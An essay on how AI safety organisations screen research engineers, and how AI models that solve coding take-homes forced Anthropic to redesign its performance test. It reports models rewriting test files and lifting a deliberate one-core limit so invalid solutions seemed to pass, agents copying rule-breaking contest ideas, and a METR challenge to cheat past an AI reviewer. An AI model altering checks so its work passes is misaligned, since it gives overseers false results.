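The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to align AI with human interests, planned much longer trials. In 2017 it offered paid internships of two to three months and expected to take many more interns than it would keep, according to its *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*. An internship that long shows how well someone usually works as well as the best they can do, but 20 interns would need 40 to 60 months of pay and supervision. By December 2017 MIRI was focusing less on interns and looking for highly skilled engineers who could work full-time.

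MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) set the hiring standard at the ability of a "high-end Google programmer". Candidates didn't need a PhD, research experience or a background in machine learning. Buck Shlegeris, a computer scientist at MIRI, talked to interested engineers and ran interviews. He also judged who was probably strong enough technically to attend a 4.5-day workshop on AI risk, which MIRI used partly for recruitment.

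OpenAI's safety team, which had about six people in 2018, wanted more specific skills from its research engineers. Daniel Ziegler, who had left a PhD at Stanford after two weeks, told Wiblin and Harris that he got his job there mostly by doing well in the interviews, which required him to write working machine-learning code quickly. The disagreement over general and job-specific tests is therefore at least as old as these teams. It arose partly because the teams did different work. OpenAI's team was already running reinforcement-learning experiments, while much of MIRI's research was theoretical. OpenAI's team was also opening a post for a software engineer with no machine-learning experience, who would build websites for collecting training data and help speed up experiments.

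In November 2021, Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a different standard in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021). He wrote that safety labs wanted to interview anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a major machine-learning library. After the release of GPT-3 in 2020, researchers could run safety experiments on a fairly capable language model, but they needed software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Six days after the piece appeared, Jones wrote on a mailing list that all of Anthropic's research "reduces to" such pull requests. That is an exaggeration if research includes choosing the right comparison, which a library's maintainers don't check.

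Jones also asked people he met in person for their thoughts on AI and the future. A commenter objected that this question would favour polished speakers and that applicants would now rehearse their answers. Jones replied that the whole test was meant only for engineers to assess themselves, and declined to discuss how Anthropic designed its interviews. The post is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic valued in 2021, but not of how it tested applicants for those qualities.

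### Triplebyte at MIRI and Redwood Research

By then, MIRI had been using a standard first test for at least two years, supplied by Triplebyte, a company that assessed programmers and matched them with employers. In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur describes applying to MIRI in 2019 after reading Shlegeris's public appeal for software engineers in the effective altruism movement to do so. Arthur found the Triplebyte quiz extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls, did a paid 14-hour programming task and attended the workshop. Shlegeris later wrote that Arthur had done well on the task, but that MIRI turned him down after the workshop because he didn't yet know enough about AI safety.

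The quiz may have made that appeal possible. An organisation that interviews every applicant has a reason to discourage unlikely ones. A first test that takes little effort to run lets it invite almost anyone, so such a test can increase the number of applicants as well as help the employer cope with them.

Passing the quiz didn't guarantee an interview. In *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), an applicant reports that Triplebyte told them they had passed "particularly well" in 2020, but that Shlegeris declined to interview them and gave no reason. He suggested other ways to impress him, and the applicant did so by completing eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Two months later, MIRI told the applicant that it had stopped hiring because of the pandemic. When the applicant tried again in 2021, an automatic reply sent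 them back to the same quiz.

Shlegeris had worked at Triplebyte before he recruited for MIRI. Triplebyte's engineers spent about 20 hours a week interviewing, and one of his projects was to develop a new coding problem and check whether its results correlated well enough with the company's other measurements. This didn't test whether the problem predicted how well people did their jobs, because the new problem could share the faults of the existing interviews. He later helped found Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does AI safety experiments, and Redwood used Triplebyte too. Judging by his career, his time at Triplebyte probably influenced that choice.

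Redwood needed a way to narrow down its applicants. About 500 people applied to its first machine-learning bootcamp, which it expanded from 20 places to 30, according to a rejection email quoted in the comments on Jones's post. Applicants to the second bootcamp, in 2022, had to take a Triplebyte test. Later that year, Redwood also used Triplebyte tests, followed by an interview, to select people for a winter research programme on interpretability.

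A general programming test suited the bootcamp fairly well, because Redwood was going to teach the machine learning. For the research programme, Redwood expected applicants to know PyTorch already. It also said the standard it required would vary with each applicant's other strengths, such as a background in mathematics or an experimental science. This is more sensible than a single pass mark, though it requires someone to read the rest of the application.

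### CodeSignal and the growth of MATS

By the 2024 application round for MATS 6.0, both Anthropic and some MATS mentors were using CodeSignal, so an applicant could reuse one score for both. Reuse would be less helpful if employers shared scores automatically. Someone with a 70% chance of passing on any given day would fail both of two independent tests 9% of the time, but would be rejected by both employers 30% of the time if they shared a single score.

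MATS's first full-scale programme had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. It accepted about a third of applicants that summer. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows, and applications grew faster than places.

The application figures in the table come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and the shares with a coding score use the counts in MATS's analysis of CodeSignal.

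| MATS cohort | Completed applications | Share with a CodeSignal score | Share at doctoral level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | Not given | 20% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 57% | 24% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 61% | 27% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 71% | 28% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | Not given | 8% |

Applications to MATS rose by 87% between cohorts 6.0 and 10.0, though they fell between 8.0 and 9.0. They rose two and a half times between 7.0 and 10.0, but 7.0 was a low point. MATS began running three fellowships a year in 2026, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, so the yearly total may now grow faster than applications per cohort. Some people apply more than once, so there are fewer applicants than applications.

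In cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, a growing share of applicants had a coding score. Each research stream reviewed its own applicants until cohort 10.0, when MATS reviewed them centrally and used language models to grade their materials. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 people in that cohort's applicant pool after removing duplicates. The first screen removed 212 of them, and the next stage, based mainly on the language models' scores, removed another 1,187. Reviewing those 1,187 applications by hand, at 15 minutes each, would have taken about 300 hours. The remaining 804 people applied to particular streams, and 126 received offers.

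The coding test had little effect on this cut because MATS left it out of the main score and used it mostly to keep a few very strong coders who would otherwise have been rejected. So when applications rose by 71% in a single cohort, MATS automated more of its selection but gave programming less weight. Having many applicants is a reason to automate the first stage, but not a reason to choose a coding screen over other automatic methods.

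MATS also replaced the standard CodeSignal test with a custom task called "MATS Chatbot Service". A custom task can be closer to the job, and applicants are less likely to have practised it. But applicants presumably couldn't reuse a score from elsewhere, and MATS can't compare raw scores on the new task with those from earlier cohorts.

### FAR.AI's shorter assessment

FAR.AI changed its test too. When it had 12 full-time staff, applicants went through a 90-minute programming assessment, two one-hour interviews and a paid work trial of one to two weeks, according to FAR.AI's *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*. By the time it had more than 30 staff, the assessment took 72 minutes and a short call came before the interviews. The interviews and the trial stayed the same length.

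Growth in roles and applicants is a weak explanation for the shorter assessment. If 1,000 people take an automatically scored test, cutting 18 minutes saves them 300 hours but saves the employer almost nothing. FAR.AI may have shortened the test so that it would discourage fewer people from applying, or it may have changed its task or supplier.

The extra call makes more sense as a response to growth. Two interviews take at least two hours of staff time per candidate, so a 20-minute call saves time if it rules out more than one candidate in six. With 60 candidates, the calls would take 20 hours. If they ruled out 20 people, FAR.AI would avoid at least 40 hours of interviews.

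### Changes with other causes

Employers also have reason to change tests because of cheating. CodeSignal (2026) reported that the rate of cheating and fraud attempts on its supervised tests rose from 16% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. These attempts included plagiarism, unauthorised use of AI and paying or persuading someone else to sit the test. CodeSignal sells cheating detection, so it benefits from alarming figures, and better detection may account for some of the rise. Even a small organisation with 50 applicants would face these problems, and employers would have had to redesign tests that AI models could solve even if applications had not grown.

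Undetected cheating does more harm when places are scarce. If an employer advances the top 100 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of those 100 cheated, only 60 honest applicants get through. If it advances 500, the same 40 cheaters take 8% of the places.

The experiments had also become more complicated, so Jones was looking for people who could handle large programs. He would have needed them even if very few people had applied. At MIRI, the pandemic mattered more than the number of applicants because it interrupted the in-person internships that had often introduced new staff to the work.

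### Preparation and training

Ziegler's preparation in 2018 was unusually well informed because he asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. He then spent about six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning full-time with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers and implemented a handful of algorithms, spending two to ten days on each, according to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). They kept fixing bugs in one implementation until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's.

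The career advice organization 80,000 Hours suggested that others do something similar. Its benchmark for general programming was being able to pass a Google software engineering interview, and it expected people who knew the basics of machine learning to need at least 200 more hours of practice. It also advised them to email the teams they wanted to join and ask for comments on their study plans. That was good advice when few people were applying, but a manager who spent 15 minutes on each of 2,000 such emails would need 500 hours.

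Guides and courses partly replace this personal advice. After Redwood turned down most applicants to its first bootcamp, some people set up an online group to study its outline curriculum together. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, now teaches machine-learning engineering for safety research. Growth probably encouraged such courses, because the work of writing a curriculum is easier to justify for several hundred people than for six.

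Standard tests also created a market for coaching. *Anthropic's CodeSignal Assessment in 2026* (2026), written by a paid coach, describes a client who had practised building an in-memory database until she could do it "in her sleep". Such repetition mostly makes someone faster at writing that one database. Ziegler also prepared for an interview, but by the end he could turn the mathematics in a paper into a working program, which was the job OpenAI wanted him to do.

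Useful preparation can still take a long time, however. At ten hours a week, 200 hours takes 20 weeks.

### Access and cut-offs

A standard test lets people without credentials show an employer what they can do. Olsson began by messaging an acquaintance, while Arthur responded to a public appeal and got a paid trial and a trip to California. OpenAI now describes its hiring as "not credential-driven", and Anthropic's fellowship has taken people with no machine-learning background.

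The evidence that the mix of applicants has changed is weaker. MATS says that the share with bachelor's degrees has grown and the doctoral share has shrunk modestly, but its own table shows the bachelor's share falling from 44% to 35% and the doctoral share rising from 20% to 28% between cohorts 6.0 and 9.0. The doctoral share then dropped to 8% in cohort 10.0, but that cohort's education levels add up to only 75%, so missing answers or a change in the form may explain much of the drop. These figures cover everyone who applied, not just those MATS accepted.

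Tests are only one barrier to getting hired. In the comments on Jones's post, an experienced engineer who was raising a child said they could work only part-time and remotely, and another asked about working remotely from Ukraine. Anthropic required people to work in person at the time, so changing the coding test would not have helped either of them.

Cut-offs can also reject good researchers. With a validity of 0.2 and normally distributed scores, a test that passes the top 20% of applicants would reject about 70% of the best tenth of researchers. Passing the top 60% would reject about 27% of them but leave three times as many people to assess, so employers with large applicant pools are tempted to set a high pass mark.

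A small example from Cohort 10.0 involves the central MATS application score rather than a coding test. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, selects his MATS trainees separately, mostly by their performance on a research task. Of 23 trainees who also went through the central process, 14 fell below its bar. Eight of those 14 (57%) were still ranked by at least one stream among the people it wanted, as were five of the nine who passed (56%). MATS concludes that its score "correctly identified" the 14 as below the bar, but this shows only that their scores were low, not that they would have been worse researchers.

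The example is also weak evidence against the cut-off, because Nanda had already chosen and trained these people, and his own process may account for some of the rankings. Streams ranked none of the other 892 rejected applicants to the empirical track, but they had invited only 11 of them to a further test or interview, so they had little chance to find good ones.

MATS could estimate how often it rejects applicants mentors would want by sending mentors a random sample of 60 rejected applicants, without identifying them as rejected. If the mentors reviewed them normally and ranked none, MATS could be 95% confident that mentors would want fewer than about 5% of the people it rejects. If they ranked ten, MATS would have good reason to lower the bar.

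## What AI models that solve the tests changed

Moving a pass mark helps only while applicants' scores still differ. Once a model can do the test, applicants who let the model do it get roughly the same score. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes how this happened to a take-home task that Hume wrote for Anthropic. Anthropic used the task to hire performance engineers, not safety researchers. Performance engineers make AI models train and run faster on specialised chips, which many safety research engineers never do. But this is the best-documented case of AI models overtaking a hiring test.

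### The simulated chip

In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus, and a post on Twitter brought in more promising applicants than the company could interview. Hume spent two weeks designing a four-hour task for them. Candidates had to speed up a program for an imaginary AI chip, which he simulated in Python. Their score was the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the program took, so lower scores were better.

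Baidya, in *Anthropic's Kernel Optimization Challenge, Part 1*, lists the most the chip can do in one cycle in the version that Anthropic later released: 12 calculations on single numbers, six on rows of eight numbers, two reads from memory, two writes and one "flow" operation, such as choosing between two values. That makes up to 12 + 6 × 8 = 60 calculations per cycle. However, no calculation can use a result from the same cycle. Adding two numbers and doubling the sum therefore takes two cycles, though the chip can do at least 12 such sums side by side. The slowest starting program does one operation at a time, which leaves most of the chip idle, and takes 147,734 cycles.

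The program moves 256 numbers down a branching tree. At each branching point, or node, it combines the number with the node's stored value, scrambles the result by a fixed recipe, and sends the number left if the result is even or right if it is odd. It does this for 16 rounds, and numbers that reach the bottom go back to the top.

Reading the node values causes the main difficulty. Each number needs one in every round, and the chip reads only two per cycle, so the program seems to need at least

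$$\frac{256\times16}{2}=2048$$

cycles. But every number starts at the top node, so the first round needs only one value. In the second round there are two possible nodes, and the program can read both once and then choose between them without going back to memory. sambhavg (2026), in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, did this for the top four levels, which the numbers pass twice in 16 rounds. That removes half of the reads and lowers the limit to about 1,024 cycles.

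Hume left machine learning out of the task because most performance engineers hadn't worked on it and could learn the details on the job. This is also the usual argument for general coding screens.

### Anecdotal evidence of prediction

About 1,000 people completed the test over a year and a half, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Hume says the test "proved predictive". His main example is an early candidate who scored far above everyone else. After joining, this engineer immediately started speeding up programs and found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. He also says that several of the team's best performers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and that Anthropic was confident enough to hire them because of their scores.

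The graduates are probably the better evidence, since many employers would have rejected them on their CVs. But these examples are all successful hires who did well on the test. Hume publishes no performance ratings or correlation between test scores and job performance, and Anthropic presumably hired few low scorers, so nobody knows how the rest would have done.

### Two redesigns

Unusually for Anthropic, the test allowed AI tools from the start. A candidate who can hand over the whole task never needs to score worse than the model does:

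$$\text{candidate's score}=\text{better of (own result, model's result)}$$

An employer can use a test to rank fewer candidates as models get better at it. If a model beats half of 1,000 candidates, those 500 can all submit its work and tie at its score, and the employer can still rank the other 500. If the model beats 95% of them, the employer can rank only 50. This example ignores candidates who improve on the model's work.

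By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried Claude Opus 4 before its release, and it beat almost every solution people had produced in four hours.

Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the starting point of version two. According to the instructions for the released test (Anthropic, 2026), candidates now began with a program that took 18,532 cycles, about an eighth of the original 147,734. Hume also added features to the chip and removed the part about using several processor cores, which Claude had already solved.

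He cut the time limit from four hours to two for a different reason. Candidates struggled to find four free hours, which delayed hiring by weeks. The first version had opened with a bug to find. The second gave more weight to clever ideas and less to debugging and writing a lot of code, which would have made it a worse test for hiring research engineers.

The second version of the test lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and then stopped, apparently because it had hit a limit on memory reads, which is where most people stop too. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a way past the limit, and after two hours it had matched the best score any person had achieved in that time. That person had relied heavily on Claude 4. In Anthropic's internal test setup, Opus 4.5 did even better in two hours.

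Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and since people still contributed a lot when working with AI on the job, he wanted a test in which they could do the same. Others suggested passing only candidates who clearly beat what Claude could do alone. But people typically spend an hour of the two-hour test understanding the problem, and by then Claude is well ahead. Hume worried that the best strategy for candidates would be to let Claude do the work and just watch.

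#### The transposition problem

Hume first chose a hard problem from his own work as the replacement. The program had to transpose a table of numbers (swap its rows and columns) while avoiding bank conflicts, in which several operations compete for the same part of memory. Opus 4.5 reorganised the entire computation so that the table didn't need transposing, an approach Hume hadn't thought of. It wouldn't have worked in the real case, so he changed the problem to rule it out. The model then seemed to be stuck, but it solved the new version when he gave it more time to reason.

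Hume thinks he should have expected this. Engineers have struggled with bank conflicts on many kinds of chips and written about them, so Claude had plenty of examples to learn from.

#### Puzzles with a tiny instruction set

Hume then turned to the programming games made by Zachtronics, in which players write programs with a small set of unusual instructions. One of the games splits a program across several small chips that hold about ten instructions each. Hume's puzzles ask for the shortest possible program in a tiny instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he gave it, so he wrote more and checked that colleagues who knew less about the problem could still outperform the model.

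The test includes no debugging tools. Candidates can add a few print statements or have a model build a proper debugger in minutes, and the test partly measures how well they choose between the two. It also consists of several separate puzzles, so one bad idea should do less damage than in the original test.

In Hume's early evidence, scores "correlate well" with the quality of candidates' past work, and a very capable colleague has beaten every candidate so far. This is encouraging, but a test that only confirmed what CVs already show would add little, and the old test was most useful for candidates with little on their CVs.

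Hume reports no results on the puzzles for any model after Opus 4.5, and ends by wondering how long they will last. It is unclear whether they lasted through 2026 or what Anthropic would use instead. Later models' scores on the original test suggest that an employer shouldn't count on the puzzles lasting.

### Scores in the open challenge

Anthropic released the original task as an open challenge with no time limit, and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and a CV. The investment firm Paradigm took over a public leaderboard for it. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* explains that each program runs on nine sets of random numbers and gets its worst score, so a lucky set can't help. It also lists some runs by AI models for reference.

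Participants have also written about their attempts. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo describes starting with almost no idea what the task meant and working through it with chatbots and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, dmytro used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to modify a program repeatedly, keeping the best versions. The table combines their scores with those published by Hume, Paradigm and sambhavg.

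| Cycles | Person or model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's test setup |
| 2,160 | Gemini 3 Pro | Automated search, about 30 minutes and $3 |
| 1,990 | GLM 5.2 | One 3-hour run |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session; about equal to the best person in 2 hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in Anthropic's test setup |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours in the setup |
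| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the setup |
| 1,474 | Tejo, with AI | No time limit |
| 1,404 | GLM 5.2 | 48 hours |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 | One 3-hour run |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved setup |
| 1,218 | sambhavg | No time limit |
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | One 4-hour run |

The first two scores are just above 2,048, so Opus 4 and Gemini probably never got past the apparent limit on reads. Gemini barely improved in another two hours of searching.

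Fable 5's score of 999 cycles is more remarkable. sambhavg counted about 65,536 calculations in a straightforward version of the task. At 60 calculations per cycle, that version would take at least 1,092 cycles, so a program that finishes in 999 must do fewer calculations or move some of them to other parts of the chip. corsix, who has worked through the problem, describes both approaches in *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* and says that fewer than 1,000 cycles is possible.

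The 999 may not be the record, because Paradigm's reference runs don't compete with the leaderboard entries. It's also unclear whether Fable 5 has beaten the best person, because Anthropic hasn't published its best human score and says only that it was substantially better than Opus 4.5's. Either way, the task no longer works as a timed test of unaided skill, because Fable 5 reached its result without guidance in four hours, the original time limit.

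### Realism given up for resistance to AI

Hume regrets losing the original test's resemblance to the job, and writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". When many engineers do a task, they leave behind code, manuals and discussions that models can learn from, so a realistic test will often be one that models have effectively been trained on. Hume's puzzles are hard for AI models because almost nobody has a reason to write such programs.

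In personnel research terms, Anthropic moved from a work sample towards a sign of general ability. This may have done less harm than Hume fears. In Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates, work samples and cognitive ability tests predict job performance about equally well on average. But nobody has measured the validity of either of Hume's tests, and candidates certainly learn less about the job from the puzzles.

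The original test also only partly imitated real work. corsix calls it an "OK proxy" for compiler engineering and points out that the simulated chip has no caches, no branching in the program and no instructions that take longer than one cycle.

More importantly, the job was changing. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, May 2026) reports that the team won awards in three categories of a contest for fast GPU programs, which had 245 submissions. AI agents wrote all of the team's code. Hume says that performance engineers at Anthropic now mostly do difficult debugging, design systems, analyse performance, work out how to verify that systems are correct, and simplify Claude's code. A four-hour exercise in writing fast programs by hand resembles the job less than it did in 2024, so the realism that the puzzles gave up was already disappearing.

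Hume would like to test the newer work directly, but says it is hard to do so objectively without a lot of time or shared context. This is probably easier when testing research engineers, because a candidate who would need months to understand a large company's training software can understand an experiment on flattery in ten minutes and start looking for flaws.

### Three meanings of a score

When an AI model can do the task, a candidate's score might reflect unaided skill, skill in directing AI, or skill in checking its output. The rules and the design of the task determine which of these the test measures, and employers can easily measure a different skill from the one they intended.

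#### Unaided skill

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells candidates to do take-home tasks and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic says otherwise. A take-home score measures unaided skill only if candidates follow this rule, and breaking it distorts scores more as models improve.

Suppose 200 people take a test at home that bans AI models, 20 of them secretly use one, and the employer advances the top 20. If the model beats half of the 180 honest candidates, the other 90 finish ahead of it and no rule-breaker advances. If it beats 95% of them, only nine honest candidates finish ahead, and rule-breakers take the other 11 places.

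Supervising candidates largely solves the problem of AI models being able to pass the tests. Anthropic still uses a live interview question from 2023, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already solve all of it, and Hume says the company's other live questions are no harder for AI to solve.

Unaided skill might be the wrong thing to measure, even if a test measures it cleanly. As quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR redesigned a study mainly because more and more developers declined to take part if they had to work without AI, although it had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. The best argument for unaided tests is that people can't check code they don't understand. For example, someone who couldn't write a sampling loop may never notice that it reads the prediction after the padding. This argument is plausible, but it justifies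 only a fairly low pass mark, and there is no good evidence on how closely the ability to write code correlates with the ability to check it.

#### Skill in directing AI

Baidya quotes someone from Paradigm calling the open challenge "a really great test for AI tool proficiency". Tejo's attempt supports this to some extent. Claude Code got stuck at about 2,700 cycles when told only to improve the program. Tejo then worked out how to overlap the calculation's stages and pack instructions into free slots, and had the model write the code. This reduced the count to 1,514, and correcting one badly chosen number lowered it to 1,474.

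But Fable 5 later reached 999 in a single run without any of that help. A task can measure how well people direct AI only while the model needs directing, and for this task that period was short.

An employer would also need to know how well the model does alone, which depends partly on the setup it runs in. In two hours, Opus 4.5 got 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session and 1,579 in Anthropic's test setup (fewer is better). A candidate who reached 1,600 with its help would look 190 cycles better than the model alone if compared with the first result, but slightly worse if compared with the second.

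Differences between models can be just as large. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. If candidates bring their own tools, a test of directing AI will partly measure who pays for the newest model. An employer should give everyone the same model in the same setup, and run the model on the test several times without a candidate to see what it achieves alone.

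Long public contests avoid some of these problems, but a good score can come mostly from other people's work. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an eight-week contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes on eight chips. More than 1,000 people took part, and most used coding agents. OpenAI says it found talented people this way. However, many entries were small changes to the leading ones, and agents sometimes copied high-scoring ideas that broke the rules. OpenAI's favourite entries in the experimental part of the contest weren't always the highest-scoring.

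#### Skill in checking what AI produced

The open challenge also tested this skill by accident. On the first day, Anthropic received several solutions below 1,300 cycles, all invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. In one kind of failure, the model rewrites the program to use several cores, which the simulator can support. The program gets no faster because Anthropic deliberately limited the chip to one core, so the model then changes the limit as if it were a bug.

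The people who submitted these solutions presumably wanted to impress Anthropic, but they didn't check their results, even though one command would have shown that the test files had changed.

Code that passes valid tests may also not be good enough to merge. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In its own version of Anthropic's challenge, the company behind tinygrad, a machine-learning library, offered an interview to people who beat its result of 1,340 cycles, but only if they did so by improving the library with code good enough to merge.

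Checking also seems to take up more of the job as agents improve. METR (2026) describes an exercise in which three staff members worked for two hours as if they had agents that could do tasks that take a person about 200 hours. The organiser found that people spent their time understanding results when the task was easy for the agents, and checking the agents' work when it was hard. A game with three players is suggestive at most, but the finding matches reports from researchers who already delegate whole experiments.

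### Which skill research engineers need

METR's findings from November 2026 suggest that tests should focus on checking and on deciding what to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original results, the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, and its updated results show some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Making a coding take-home longer therefore won't work for long. With a doubling every four months, a four-hour test would have to grow to 32 hours within a year to stay equally hard for models, and few candidates would accept even a ten-hour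 test.

Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment, such as designing evaluations, which is a large part of many safety research engineers' work. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Two Epoch AI publications also support this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence.

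The gap may close if models' progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that is harder to score. For now, employers learn more from whether a candidate asks for a missing comparison than from whether the candidate can write the code to run it.

#### Changes at safety organisations

Safety teams have so far changed their rules and materials more visibly than their scoring. Apollo Research says it looks for fluent daily use of coding agents in every applicant. Google DeepMind's safety team and MATS let candidates use AI in coding tests, while Anthropic banned it in the notebook exercise for its fellows. A good result on that exercise therefore means something different from a good result at Google DeepMind.

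METR has tried a more original challenge, which appears on *METR*, a page where the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown introduces the organization to possible applicants. People can either speed up a program for a graphics chip or try to get a high score by cheating without an AI reviewer noticing. METR has to detect models that cheat in its evaluations, and someone who can find weaknesses in a scoring system may well be good at protecting one.

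#### Testing candidates on AI's real mistakes

A safety team could directly test how well candidates check AI agents' work by giving them ten short reports on experiments the agents ran, along with the code and some raw results. Five of the reports would contain a serious fault and five would be sound. Candidates could use AI, and would have to say which results they would trust and why.

Suppose Kofi rejects all five faulty reports and four of the sound ones, while Lena rejects four faulty reports and none of the sound ones. If the employer counted only the faults found, Kofi would win. A better score subtracts the share of sound reports rejected from the share of faulty ones:

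$$\text{Kofi}: 1.0-0.8=0.2\qquad\text{Lena}: 0.8-0=0.8$$

Kofi would make his team rerun almost everything. With only five reports of each kind, one lucky guess changes a score by 0.2, so 20 very short reports would be better than ten. The score should also reflect candidates' reasons as well as their verdicts.

The faults could come from the team's own records, since agents make mistakes every week and staff catch some of them. A test built from these mistakes would avoid much of Hume's trade-off, because tasks that models get wrong in real experiments are realistic and, at least for a while, resistant to AI. Staff would have to remove confidential details and explain each experiment's background in a paragraph, which would rule out some of the most interesting cases.

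The employer would also need to replace reports over time. Before each hiring round, it could have the newest model review each report several times, then drop those whose faults the model reliably finds. This would keep the test up to date with the models, but scores from different rounds would no longer be comparable.
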